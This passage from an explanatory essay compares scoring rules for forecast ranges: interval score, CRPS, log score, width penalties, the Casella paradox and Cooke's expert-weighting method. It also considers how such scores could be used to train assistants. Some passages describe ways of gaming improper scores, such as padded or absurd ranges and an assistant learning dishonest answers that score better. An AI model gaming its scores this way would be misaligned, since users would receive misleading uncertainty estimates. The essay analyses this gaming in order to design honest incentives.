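where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At every threshold x, the forecast gives a probability that the true value is x or less. The CRPS squares the gap between that probability and what happened, then adds up the results over all thresholds. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. For a forecaster whose honest belief is a normal curve, the expected CRPS is the standard deviation divided by √π, so it is 5.6 for the forecaster in the first row of the earlier table and 2.8 for the expert.

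Forecasters can compute the CRPS without a formula for the forecast distribution F. It equals the average distance between the actual value y and random draws from F, minus half the average distance between two such draws. A model that can produce many plausible values for a cost can therefore be scored directly on those values.

### Why not use the log score?

The logarithmic score is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the forecast's probability density at the true value y. It too is strictly proper. Under regularity conditions, it is essentially the only proper score that depends on the forecast only through that density, a result that Gneiting and Raftery credit to Bernardo. Without the logarithm, a forecaster could gain by reporting a sharper peak than they believe.

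| Score | What the forecaster must supply | How a distant miss counts | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score | Two bounds and a nominal level | In proportion to distance, 2/α per unit | Width plus a penalty, in the units of the estimate |
| WIS | A median and several ranges | In proportion to distance, 1 per unit | Like an absolute error |
| CRPS | A full distribution, or draws from it | In proportion to distance, about 1 per unit | Like an absolute error |
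| Log score | The density at the true value | By how unlikely it was, without limit | No natural unit |

The first difference is practical, because a range doesn't always give enough information to compute the log score. "Between $10,000 and $80,000, with 90% probability" doesn't specify how the other 10% is spread, so the log score is undefined if the kitchen costs $95,000. Bracher and colleagues point out that filling this gap would require strong assumptions about the tails. Outcomes outside the range are too common to ignore. With forecasts for more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model will on average have one outcome a week outside its 98% range.

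The scores can also rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The true number is 190. The first forecast does better on the log score, 9.37 to 9.69 (lower is better on both scores), because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The second does better on the WIS, 88.9 to 105.3, according to the figures in Bracher, Ray and colleagues' *Correction* (2022), because its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that planned for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds with the first forecast and 128 with the second, so the second was more useful, although neither was good.

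Bracher and colleagues argue that the log score may suit cases in which a single misguided forecast is very harmful. A forecast that gives no probability to what happens gets an infinite penalty, which later good forecasts can't offset. The organizers of the FluSight influenza forecasting challenge capped the log score for this reason, and the cap made it improper.

The interval score also penalizes large misses heavily. For the normal belief with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, a true value of 150 gives the honest 90% range a score of 704, about 17 times what the forecaster expected. The CRPS would be 44, about 8 times its expected value. A few large misses can therefore decide a comparison based on the interval score, especially at high nominal levels, so the individual scores are worth checking as well as the average.

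People can understand a penalty equal to the width of the range, plus $20 for each dollar by which the true value falls outside it, without knowing any statistics. A log score of 9.37 means little by itself, and it changes by a constant if the forecaster switches from dollars to thousands of dollars. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, thinks it is sometimes worth giving up properness for a score that people learning to make predictions can understand. That may be reasonable in a training game, but it is riskier for an assistant trained to maximize its score, because the assistant may learn to give dishonest answers that score better than honest ones.

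For ranges given in conversation, the interval score is the natural choice because it needs only two bounds and a level. If the assistant can also give a median and a second range, the WIS uses them and is less sensitive to extreme misses. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so no choice is neutral. They also report that no proper score can reliably assess the far tails, because for any forecast there is another with a very different tail and almost the same expected score. A good average score is therefore weak evidence about an assistant's one-in-a-thousand estimates.

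### No score rewards the narrowest range

A belief about a continuous quantity is consistent with many 90% ranges, such as the one from the 5% to the 95% quantile or the one from the 1% to the 91%. Brehmer and Gneiting show that no score can elicit "any range with 90% probability", so whoever asks for a range has to specify which one they want. Their paper examines three ways to specify it.

The central range, which Brehmer and Gneiting call equal-tailed, is elicitable, as the derivation above shows. The modal interval, the range of a fixed width most likely to contain the true value, is also elicitable. Its score gives one point for a hit and none for a miss, and they prove that this is essentially the only score that makes the modal interval the best answer. Rewarding hits encourages enormous ranges only when the forecaster chooses the width, so it is the right incentive if a user asks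 "which $10,000 range is the kitchen most likely to fall in?"

The shortest range with 90% probability is not elicitable in general. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example that can be applied to a repair bill. On one diagnosis, the bill has a 90% chance of being between $0 and $1,000, spread evenly, and a 10% chance of being between $2,000 and $5,000, so the shortest 90% range is $0 to $1,000. On another diagnosis, the 90% is spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, so the shortest range is $0 to $2,000.

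Now suppose the mechanic gives the second diagnosis a tiny probability. The chance of a bill under $1,000 is now slightly less than 90%, so the shortest 90% range jumps to $0 to $2,000. A range's expected score is the average of its expected scores under the two diagnoses, weighted by their probabilities. If "$0 to $1,000" scores strictly better than "$0 to $2,000" under the first diagnosis, it must still score better when the second is unlikely enough. So even if a score makes the shortest 90% range the best answer under each diagnosis alone, it will fail to do so for some mixtures of the two.

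One exception is a belief that is symmetric with a single peak, like a normal curve. Its shortest range is also the central one, so the interval score rewards it. For some other families, including mixtures of normal curves, Brehmer and Gneiting leave the question open.

Cost distributions are rarely symmetric. For the lognormal curve fitted to all kitchens, the central 90% range is about $4,000 to $150,000, and the shortest is about $500 to $100,000. A user who asks for "the narrowest 90% range" would get a range a third narrower, but with an absurd lower bound and a 10% chance of a cost above the top, instead of 5%. An assistant that honestly gave this range would have a worse expected interval score, about $286,000 compared with $263,000 for the central range. Training on the interval score would therefore teach it to give the central range instead of the one the user asked for.

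An assistant can still work out the shortest range from its belief and report it, but no score on those ranges alone can ensure that it does so honestly. Scoring the quantiles behind the answer makes more sense. In conversation, the assistant could give the central range and mention a 5% chance that the cost falls below it and a 5% chance that it falls above. If the homeowner mainly wants to know how high the bill might go, "nine in ten kitchens cost less than $100,000" is almost the same as the shortest range but easier to understand, and the pinball loss can score it.

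When an assistant estimates small counts, coverage above the nominal level isn't necessarily a sign of padding. Brehmer and Gneiting consider a count that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. This count has four valid central 80% ranges, from "1 to 2" to "0 to 3". Their coverage runs from 80% to 100%, but they all have the same expected interval score.

### Comparing dollars with millions of dollars

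The interval score is in the units of the estimate, so when an assistant answers unrelated questions, a few with huge answers can dominate a plain average. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) faced this problem in *QuantSightBench*, which tested language models on 1,000 forecasting questions whose answers ranged from fractions to more than 100,000. They therefore take the logarithm of both bounds and of the true value before computing the score.

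Honest bounds are still the best answer when the pinball loss is applied to logarithms, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of numbers. A cost is below $150,000 exactly when its logarithm is below the logarithm of $150,000, so the two events have the same probability. The 95% quantile of the logarithm is therefore the logarithm of the 95% quantile. This is the case s(y) = ln y in Gneiting and Raftery's theorem.

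On a log scale, the width of a range is the logarithm of the ratio between its bounds, so "$10,000 to $80,000" and "$1 million to $8 million" are equally wide. The 90% range for a major remodel of a large kitchen has a width of 1.8, compared with 3.7 for an unspecified kitchen, so the assistant now gets credit for knowing more. The log scale also changes which 90% range is narrowest. With the lognormal curve, it is the central one, $4,000 to $150,000.

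If the score is divided by the true value, so that misses count as percentages, an honest range is no longer the best answer. Gneiting (2009) proves in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that if the assistant's belief has density f(y), multiplying the score by a weight w(y) makes its best answer the one that would be honest for a belief with density proportional to w(y)f(y). Dividing by y gives expensive outcomes less weight, so both bounds move down. For the unspecified kitchen, the best "90%" range becomes about $1,100 to $43,000. It contains the true cost only 70% of the time, and almost all of the misses are kitchens that cost more than $43,000.

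Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset shows how badly a score can misrank single-number forecasts. One forecaster knew exactly how the computer generated the values and reported the correct mean each day. Another always answered 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the second forecaster's average percentage error was about one eighteenth of the first's. Yet surveys that Gneiting cites found that up to 52% of the businesses and organizations surveyed used average percentage error.

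The trouble comes from dividing by something the forecaster doesn't yet know. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that you can divide the forecast and the outcome by a quantity known beforehand, such as a past observation. Taking the logarithm of the finished score, instead of scoring the logarithms of the forecast and outcome, makes the score improper, and overconfident models came out best in their simulated example.

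Whether to score estimates on a log scale or the natural scale depends on which errors matter. Bracher and colleagues argue for the natural scale in public health, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Bosse and colleagues reply that the natural scale penalizes a model only slightly for missing the start of an outbreak, when numbers are still low. When they rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a log scale, the models' average rankings changed considerably, although the combined forecast stayed first on both scales. Dollars are the right unit for a homeowner with one budget, but an assistant that estimates kitchen costs, populations and distances has no common unit for adding up its errors, so ratios are a reasonable substitute. The log score avoids the choice, because the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the same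 on either scale.

Logarithms are undefined for zero and negative numbers. A positive lower bound close to zero can also cause trouble, because it makes the ratio between the bounds enormous. The usual remedy is to add a small constant a to the bounds and the true value before taking logarithms. Bosse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that this makes little difference to values above 5a and a negligible difference to values above 50a. The constant has to suit the unit, since adding 1 to a kitchen's cost adds $1 if the assistant answers in dollars but $1,000 if it answers in thousands of dollars. Whoever runs the test has to fix the constant in advance. For quantities that can be well below zero, such as a company's profit or a country's growth rate, it is simpler to keep the ordinary interval score and divide it by the size of a typical past change, which the forecaster can know before answering.

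## Which ways of trading width against accuracy backfire?

The interval score penalizes every miss according to its distance from the range. Simpler scores could count hits, compare the hit rate with 90%, or deduct something for width, but a forecaster who tries to maximize any of these ends up giving ranges that nobody would want. Rewarding hits alone, for example, encourages unlimited ranges unless someone else fixes the width.

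### Aiming for a 90% hit rate

Forecasters can game a scheme that rewards hit rates close to 90%, even though it seems to remove the reason for padding. The trick, from Dorst's post with Mandelkern, is to give nine unlimited ranges and one absurd one. This does better than honesty because it gets exactly nine hits in ten every time, while luck lets a perfectly calibrated forecaster do so only 39% of the time.

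If the evaluator checks coverage separately for kitchens, populations and dates, the cheat can repeat the trick within each group. If he doesn't know how the evaluator will group the questions, he can roll a ten-sided die for each one, giving an absurd range on a 1 and an unlimited range otherwise. His hits are then distributed like an honest forecaster's in every group.

Sorting still helps a little. It exposes a forecaster who misses mostly on one kind of question, like the one who narrowed his ranges for the hard kitchens. Sorting by width also exposes the die-roller, because his unlimited ranges always hit and his absurd ones never do. But every split leaves fewer ranges in each group. And Ada, who gives every homeowner the same range, passes the test by width without knowing anything about the job.

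Coverage targets do less harm when they are used to test fixed formulas than when they are used to train an assistant, because the assistant can learn to change its intervals to pass. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, describes a study in which L'Ecuyer and colleagues tested formulas for 95% intervals on 2,400 numerical tasks. A formula failed a task if its intervals contained the true value fewer than 927 times in 1,000. One popular method, which resamples the data, failed 1,698 tasks, while Student's t, the standard textbook interval, failed three.

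A stricter evaluator might require 90% coverage and reward the smallest average width. Almudevar (2026), in *Revisiting the Lost Submarine Problem*, works out the best response to such a rule in an old statistical puzzle. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull of a lost submarine of known length. Rescuers need a range for the position of the hatch, which is in the middle of the hull. If the bubbles are almost a hull's length apart, the hatch must be close to their midpoint. If they are close together, the hatch could be almost half a hull's length from their midpoint, on either side.

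In 90% of cases, the rule with the smallest average width gives a range certain to contain the hatch. In the other 10%, when the bubbles are closest together, it gives a single point. For a submarine 100 metres long, this happens when the bubbles are less than about 5 metres apart. The average width is 57 metres, compared with 60 for rescuers who give an honest 90% range every time. At 50% coverage the difference is larger, 24 metres against 33. In Gneiting and Raftery's simulation, ranges shrank to a point when the outcome was most uncertain, for the same reason.

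Almudevar considers the rule arguably reasonable for rescuers who want to limit their search time, because it directs their effort to where certainty is easiest to get. But it doesn't help a crew whose bubbles rose close together. An assistant's users are in the crew's position, since each needs a good range for their own question and gains nothing from a good range for someone else's.

### One point for a hit, minus a charge for width

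Instead of fixing the coverage, an evaluator can put a price on width, giving one point for a hit and deducting k times the width. Suppose the forecaster's belief about a cost follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The best range is centred on the middle of the curve, which leaves only its half-width h to choose. If Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, the expected score is

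2Φ(h/σ) − 1 − 2kh.

Widening the range pays as long as the probability density at its ends is greater than k. The best half-width is therefore where the two are equal:

exp(−h²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) = k, so h = σ√(−2 ln(kσ√(2π))).

The density is highest at the centre, where it is about 0.4/σ. Once σ exceeds about 0.4/k, the density is below k everywhere, so widening the interval never helps and the best half-width is zero. The textbook chapter *Interval Estimation II* derives the same formula and threshold.

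The table uses thousands of dollars and k = 0.02, so a range $50,000 wide costs as much as a hit earns.

| σ | Best half-width | Coverage of best range | Expected score of best range | Expected score of honest 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3 | 90% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 76% | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 11.3 | 55% | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0 | −0.42 |

At σ = 5, the honest 90% range happens to be almost exactly the best answer. As the forecaster's uncertainty grows, the best range widens too slowly, reaches a maximum half-width of about 12, and then shrinks. At σ = 20 it is a single point, so a very uncertain forecaster has to look completely certain to get the best score. Any point, even "$1", scores as well as the forecaster's best guess, because a point incurs no width penalty and has no chance of being exactly right.

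Lowering k, the penalty on width, only moves the problem to other forecasts. To make the 90% range the best answer at σ = 20, k has to be about 0.005, but with that penalty the best range at σ = 5 covers 98%. The evaluator would have to know how uncertain the forecaster is before setting k, and the range was supposed to reveal that uncertainty. Owen points out that anyone who sets k also, in effect, chooses a confidence level, which may differ from the stated one.

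### The paradox of Casella, Hwang and Robert

Statisticians ran into this problem with confidence intervals, ranges for a fixed unknown quantity such as a population average. Casella and Hwang (1991), in *Evaluating Confidence Sets Using Loss Functions*, combined width and coverage in a linear score of this kind. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, showed how such a score can go wrong.

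For a sample of size n from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, Student's t interval for the mean extends a fixed multiple of s/√n on either side of the sample average, where s is the sample's standard deviation. *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation* (Kabaila, 2012) states that if the statistician starts from the standard prior that expresses no knowledge of the mean or variance, the interval with the best expected linear score is a very poor one rather than Student's.

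As in the table, this happens because the statistician's belief about the mean gets flatter as the sample varies more, until its peak falls below k. With ten kitchens and k = 0.02, the best interval for the average cost has zero width once s exceeds about $61,000.

Owen recounts another version, which the statistician James Berger told to Casella and his co-authors. Under the linear score, whatever the true mean and variance are, Student's interval has a lower average score than a rule that gives a single point when s is large and Student's interval otherwise. When Student's interval is wider than $50,000, the penalty for width is more than one point, so the score is negative even if the interval contains the true mean. Replacing the interval with a point raises the score to zero.

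Casella and colleagues proposed replacing k times the width with a nonlinear function of the width. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, give their best-known example, which charges

width / (width + λ)

for some positive constant λ. This charge approaches one point as the range widens but never reaches it, so a hit is always worth something. According to a summary by the blogger madhadron, in *Asymptotically heavier tailed distributions*, the charge has to level off at exactly one point. If the limit is higher the paradox returns, and if it is lower the best answer can be an unlimited range.

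The new penalty prevents the collapse but doesn't let the evaluator choose the confidence level. For a normal belief with λ = 20, the best range covers 94% at σ = 5 and 97% at σ = 20. The best range always covers at least 94%, so no value of λ makes a 90% range the best answer.

Kabaila shows that dividing the width by the true σ also removes the paradox and, with the right k, makes Student's interval the best answer. But he advises against using this approach more widely, because he thinks width and coverage are too different to add together. He would rather minimize average width while requiring that coverage never fall below the nominal level, whatever the true parameters are. That doesn't rule out the submarine trick, which covers the hatch 90% of the time wherever the hatch is.

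### Charging for the distance of a miss

Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, follow Berger in attributing the paradox to a width penalty that can grow without limit, while the penalty for a miss never exceeds the one point a hit would have earned. They also find it implausible that all wrong answers should count the same in science, where getting closer to the truth usually helps. They suggest a penalty equal to α times the half-width plus the distance by which the range misses the true value. Multiplying this by 2/α gives the interval score.

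The collapse can't happen under this score because the penalty for a miss grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. If σ doubles, both the width of the honest range and the expected distance of a miss double. A forecaster with a normal belief who gives a single number instead of an honest 90% range has an expected penalty almost four times as high, whether σ is 5 or 20. Capping the penalty would bring back the mismatch, which matters in training. The constant α is also easier to choose than k, because it has no units and follows directly from the confidence level.

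This answers Dorst's question about how much to reward narrow ranges. He suspected there might be no sound answer, because researchers have had trouble designing incentives for "imprecise probabilities", where someone gives a range for a probability instead of a single figure. He wasn't sure whether the same difficulty applied to ranges for ordinary numbers.

Trading width against accuracy doesn't backfire as long as the evaluator fixes the confidence level and asks for a central range, because honest bounds are then the best answer under the interval score. Dorst's nine unlimited ranges would each incur an infinite penalty.

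Some penalties that grow with distance work less well. Rice and colleagues also consider a penalty based on the truth's squared distance from the centre of the range, divided by the range's half-width. The best range is then the mean plus or minus a fixed number of standard deviations. If the evaluator sets that number to give a 90% range for a normal belief, the best range for the unspecified kitchen runs from about −$70,000 to $160,000. Yaniv and Foster's penalty also grows with distance, but at the weight that fits their listeners' choices, the best range for a normal belief contains the truth only about half the time.

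### Ranking ranges by coverage and width

Sometimes an evaluator can't specify which kind of range they want, for example when they have only past ranges labelled "90%", some central and others the shortest the forecasters could give. Askanazi and colleagues ask how to rank two such forecasters from a long record of their ranges and the outcomes, and conclude that the problem is "perhaps unsolvable".

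They want a score that accepts extra width in return for enough extra coverage, avoids the Casella paradox, and gives its best value to the shortest calibrated range. The evaluator should also be able to compute it without knowing the true distribution of outcomes or which quantiles the forecasters had in mind. None of the popular scores they examine satisfies all these conditions in general. The common practice of discarding miscalibrated forecasters and choosing the narrowest of the rest doesn't help evaluators choose between two forecasters who both fall short of the target coverage, even if one has 89% coverage and the other 50%.

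Treating one percentage point of missing coverage as equal to 1% of extra width rewards a forecaster with a normally distributed belief for giving ranges that are too narrow, because cutting coverage from 95% to 94% makes the range about 4% narrower. Askanazi and colleagues calculate that a penalty about five times as high for missing coverage would stop this, but the right penalty depends on the shape of the distribution. They also warn that measuring width in percentages is suitable only for forecasts already made. Halving the width improves the score by the same amount however narrow the range already is, so a forecaster who knew the rule would keep halving it.

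Multiplying instead of adding doesn't solve the problem. In one score, from Schlag and van der Weele, a miss earns nothing and a hit earns more when the range rules out a larger share of the possible values, much as in Dorst and Mandelkern's theory of guessing. In the simplest version, the reward for a hit equals that share. If the possible values run from 0 to 100 and the belief is a normal curve centred on 50, the range with the highest expected score covers about 95% of the probability at σ = 5 but only about 70% at σ = 20.

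Askanazi and colleagues also object to the interval score. Their example is a distribution between 0 and 1 with most of its probability near zero. The shortest 75% range runs from 0 to 0.13. A range from 0.02 to 0.21 is wider and covers only 70%, yet it gets a better expected interval score (0.26 compared with 0.29, where lower is better).

The calculation is right, but the honest central range, from 0.01 to 0.19, scores better than both the shortest range and the rival (0.255, against 0.262 for the rival). The shortest range does badly because all of its misses are above its upper bound, some far above it. If the evaluator asked for a central range, the score is right to rank the rival above the shortest range, since the rival's bounds are closer to the requested quantiles. The score is unfair only to a forecaster who thought "a 75% range" meant the shortest one.

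The objection applies to the interval score when nobody has specified the quantiles and beliefs may be skewed. Askanazi and colleagues accept that the score works for stated quantiles, and that there is no conflict when beliefs are normally distributed, because the shortest range is then also the central one. Someone testing an assistant can avoid the problem by asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles, but a ranking of old ranges collected without specified quantiles will partly depend on what each forecaster took "90%" to mean.

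Askanazi and colleagues recommend replacing ranges with full probability distributions, which can be compared using proper scores without agreeing on quantiles. An assistant could give the evaluator a distribution, or enough quantiles to approximate one, and still give the user a single range.

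## How does Cooke's method weigh statistical accuracy against information?

Since the 1980s, risk analysts have needed a workable way to rank forecasters by coverage and width, though there may be no perfect way to do it. When there is no data on, say, how toxic a new substance is to humans, they ask a panel of experts for ranges and must decide whose ranges to rely on. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method, the Classical Model, gives each expert one score for calibration and one for informativeness, and multiplies them. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease.

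The experts give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the analyst needs help with. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or will soon learn them. An expert's record on the calibration questions determines how much weight the analyst gives their answers to the target questions.

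### Four bins and a p-value

Three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert's quantiles are right, the bins should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Cooke calls calibration "statistical accuracy" and measures it with a p-value, the probability that an expert with correct quantiles would do at least this badly by chance. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the calculation. For N questions, if bin k catches a share sₖ of the true values and should catch pₖ,

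T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

T is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as the differences between them increase. If the quantiles are correct and the questions are independent, T roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the probability that a variable with that distribution exceeds T. The calculation for ten questions follows.

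| True values in each bin | T | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.0018 |

No expert can score above 0.83 on ten questions, because a perfect score would require fractional counts in the bins. The expert with counts of 3, 2, 2, 3 gave "90%" ranges that contained the true value four times in ten, about as often as the "95%" ranges of Yaniv and Foster's respondents. The ranges from the expert with counts of 0, 5, 5, 0 always contained the true value, which suggests they were too wide, but ten questions are too few to show that.

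Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts with identical ranges, one of whom also gets four medians exactly right. The method counts an exact hit in the lower bin, so this expert has bin counts of 1, 6, 2, 1 and scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. They recommend treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

### Information against a background

The information score measures how far an expert's distribution is from a broad background distribution. For each calibration question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains the true value and every expert's quantiles, then extends it by 10% at each end. The analyst usually spreads the background probability evenly over this extended interval. If bin k takes up a share rₖ of the interval, the information score for the question is the sum of pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ). The expert's overall information score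 is the average over all questions.

Hanea and Nane give examples for a percentage, with a background from 0 to 100. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, so halving the range adds about 0.6. But information differs from sharpness. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15 because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17, even though their range is three times as wide as 40 to 60.

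### Why accuracy dominates

An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, or zero if accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst usually sets the cutoff to the value that gives the combined panel the best score.

Suppose the expert with 1, 4, 4, 1 has an information score of 1 and the expert with 3, 2, 2, 3 has a score of 3. Multiplying these scores by statistical accuracy gives 0.83 and 0.005, so the less informative expert still gets about 150 times the weight. To get equal weight, the second expert would need an information score about 460 times the first expert's, and each halving of a narrow range adds only 0.6 to the score.

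This happens because T grows with the number of questions and the p-value falls almost exponentially as T grows, while information is an average. If the second expert's answers followed the same pattern over twenty questions, with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6, the accuracy score would fall from 0.0018 to about 0.000001, but information would stay about the same. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that information typically varies by a factor of about three among the experts in a study, while accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. Differences in information therefore matter mainly between experts with similar accuracy.

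### Honesty pays only over many questions

Colson and Cooke describe the weights as "asymptotically" strictly proper, meaning strictly proper for large sets of questions. With ten questions, experts may score better by giving answers that differ slightly from their beliefs. Suppose an expert's beliefs follow normal curves and her honest 90% ranges are a third as wide as the background. With ten questions and no cutoff, she can raise the expected product of her scores by about 8% by making her ranges 15% narrower, so that they contain the truth only 84% of the time. With 100 questions, the same narrowing would cut her expected accuracy score from about 0.5 to 0.2, while still raising her information score by only a fifth.

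Cooke rejects the alternative of scoring each question separately with a proper rule, such as the interval score, and adding up the results. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) repeat an example in which an expert says that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Her total score after 100 tosses is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, so the total doesn't show whether her probability was right. Adding up proper scores still ranks forecasters sensibly, because a rival who noticed the bias and said 95% would score much better on 100 heads. But to find out whether one forecaster is calibrated, the evaluator also has to compare frequencies, as Cooke does.

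### How well do experts and their weights do?

Most experts fail the accuracy test. In the 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 that Colson and Cooke review, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. If all the experts had been calibrated, only about 16 should have scored below 0.05. With 16 more studies included, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report a similar share above 0.05, 133 of 516, in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. All of these experts were established specialists answering questions about their own fields.

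Colson and Cooke (2017) compared Cooke's weights with the obvious alternative, an equal-weight average of all the experts' distributions. They fitted Cooke's weights to 80% of each study's calibration questions, compared the two methods on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Cooke's weights got a higher product of accuracy and information in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that they scored higher in 42 of the 49 studies in the larger set.

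The weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but their average accuracy score on the test questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. Cooke and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a modest penalty.

However, this test favours narrow ranges. A study with ten calibration questions leaves only two for each test, and two questions rarely expose overprecision. Suppose someone takes calibrated 90% ranges with an information score of 0.5 and shrinks them until they contain the truth only 70% of the time. If errors follow a normal curve, the expected accuracy score on two questions falls from 0.56 to 0.40, but the information score rises to about 0.9. The product of the two scores rises by more than a quarter, although the person knows no more than before. So the 26 wins alone don't show that the weights found the experts who knew more.

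Prediction error is better evidence, because narrowing a range around its median doesn't bring the median any closer to the truth. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a single number from a panel, over 570 questions. The simplest, averaging the experts' medians, produced errors 1.46 times as large as those from the median of the equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as those from the median of the performance-weighted one. Compared with averaging, the other two methods therefore reduced error by 32% and 39%, though Cooke and colleagues describe the improvements as 46% and 65%.

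Most of the gain therefore comes from combining whole distributions. Performance weights reduce the remaining error by only about 12%, and the comparison seems to test the weights on the same questions used to fit them, which would overstate their benefit. But an earlier study by Eggstaff and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke describe, tested the weights on questions not used to fit them. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions, many of them overlapping.

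Combining distributions matters even more for ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the bounds gives 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely. Averaging the distributions gives a range from about 0 to 11. Combinations made by averaging quantiles failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies. An assistant that generates several ranges for the same question and averages their bounds would make the same mistake.

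### Too few questions, or too similar

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions, and Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 for larger studies. They also show that with ten questions the distribution of T is far from chi-squared, which is another reason not to take the exact scores seriously. Removing one question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more.

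The weights can be just as unstable. In a study with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them went from having none of the weight to having all of it, depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

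Adding questions helps less when the answers depend on a shared factor. If the price of timber jumps unexpectedly, most kitchens will cost more than expected, and a calibrated estimator will miss many of them in the same direction. In Calleo's simulations (*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, 2026), the usual test rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts instead of 5%. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in three social-science studies were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 after allowing for what the expert knows, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones. Calleo proposes corrected scores that remove most of the false rejections, but the result for an individual expert still depends on how the analyst models the connections between questions.

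The background range causes a different problem, because one expert can change another's information score. Suppose two experts' quantiles, 40, 50, 60 and 30, 50, 70, are costs in thousands of dollars, and a colleague's extreme estimate stretches the background from 0–100 to 0–1,000. Their information scores rise from 1.1 and 0.55 to 3.3 and 2.7, so the sharper expert's score goes from twice the other's to only about a fifth higher. Hanea and Nane say that no theory determines the shape of the background and advise analysts to check how much the results depend on it. The effect on the weights is usually limited, since they depend mostly on accuracy, and an analyst can avoid the problem by fixing the range in advance.

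### Does a good record carry over?

Performance weights make sense only if the experts who do well on the calibration questions also do well on the target questions. The first tests of this gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke recount that Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and predicted it with weights fitted to the rest. He found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

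Cooke replied that leaving out one question is biased against his weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts predicted the tosses equally well, so his method weights them equally and the combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The objection is sound, which is why the later tests leave out a fifth of the questions.

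Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts could be luck. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, giving each made-up expert a random mix of real experts' answers. If skill doesn't persist from question to question, real panels should look like shuffled ones. But the average accuracy of the real panel was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 of 49 studies, when chance would produce two or three.

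This shows that experts perform consistently across a set of calibration questions, but skill isn't always the reason. An expert who was tired throughout the session would do consistently badly, and so would one who guessed wrong about something that affected all the answers, like the price of timber. It also remains an assumption that the consistency extends to the target questions, because their answers rarely become known.

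In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the method to 58 people's forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. They found that performance weights can improve a panel's estimates, but that this can't be guaranteed beforehand. They think the main benefit is that the analyst can check which combination works best, even if that is the equal-weight one.

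### Scoring an assistant this way

Two recent projects apply parts of this approach to language models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) combined models' answers to multiple-choice questions, weighting each model "Cooke-style" by how well it did on a sample of questions with known answers. With three strong models, accuracy on a hard benchmark rose from 86.0% with equal averaging to 88.0% with these weights. With seven models of mixed quality, it rose from 83.8% to 87.8%, about as good as the best single model.

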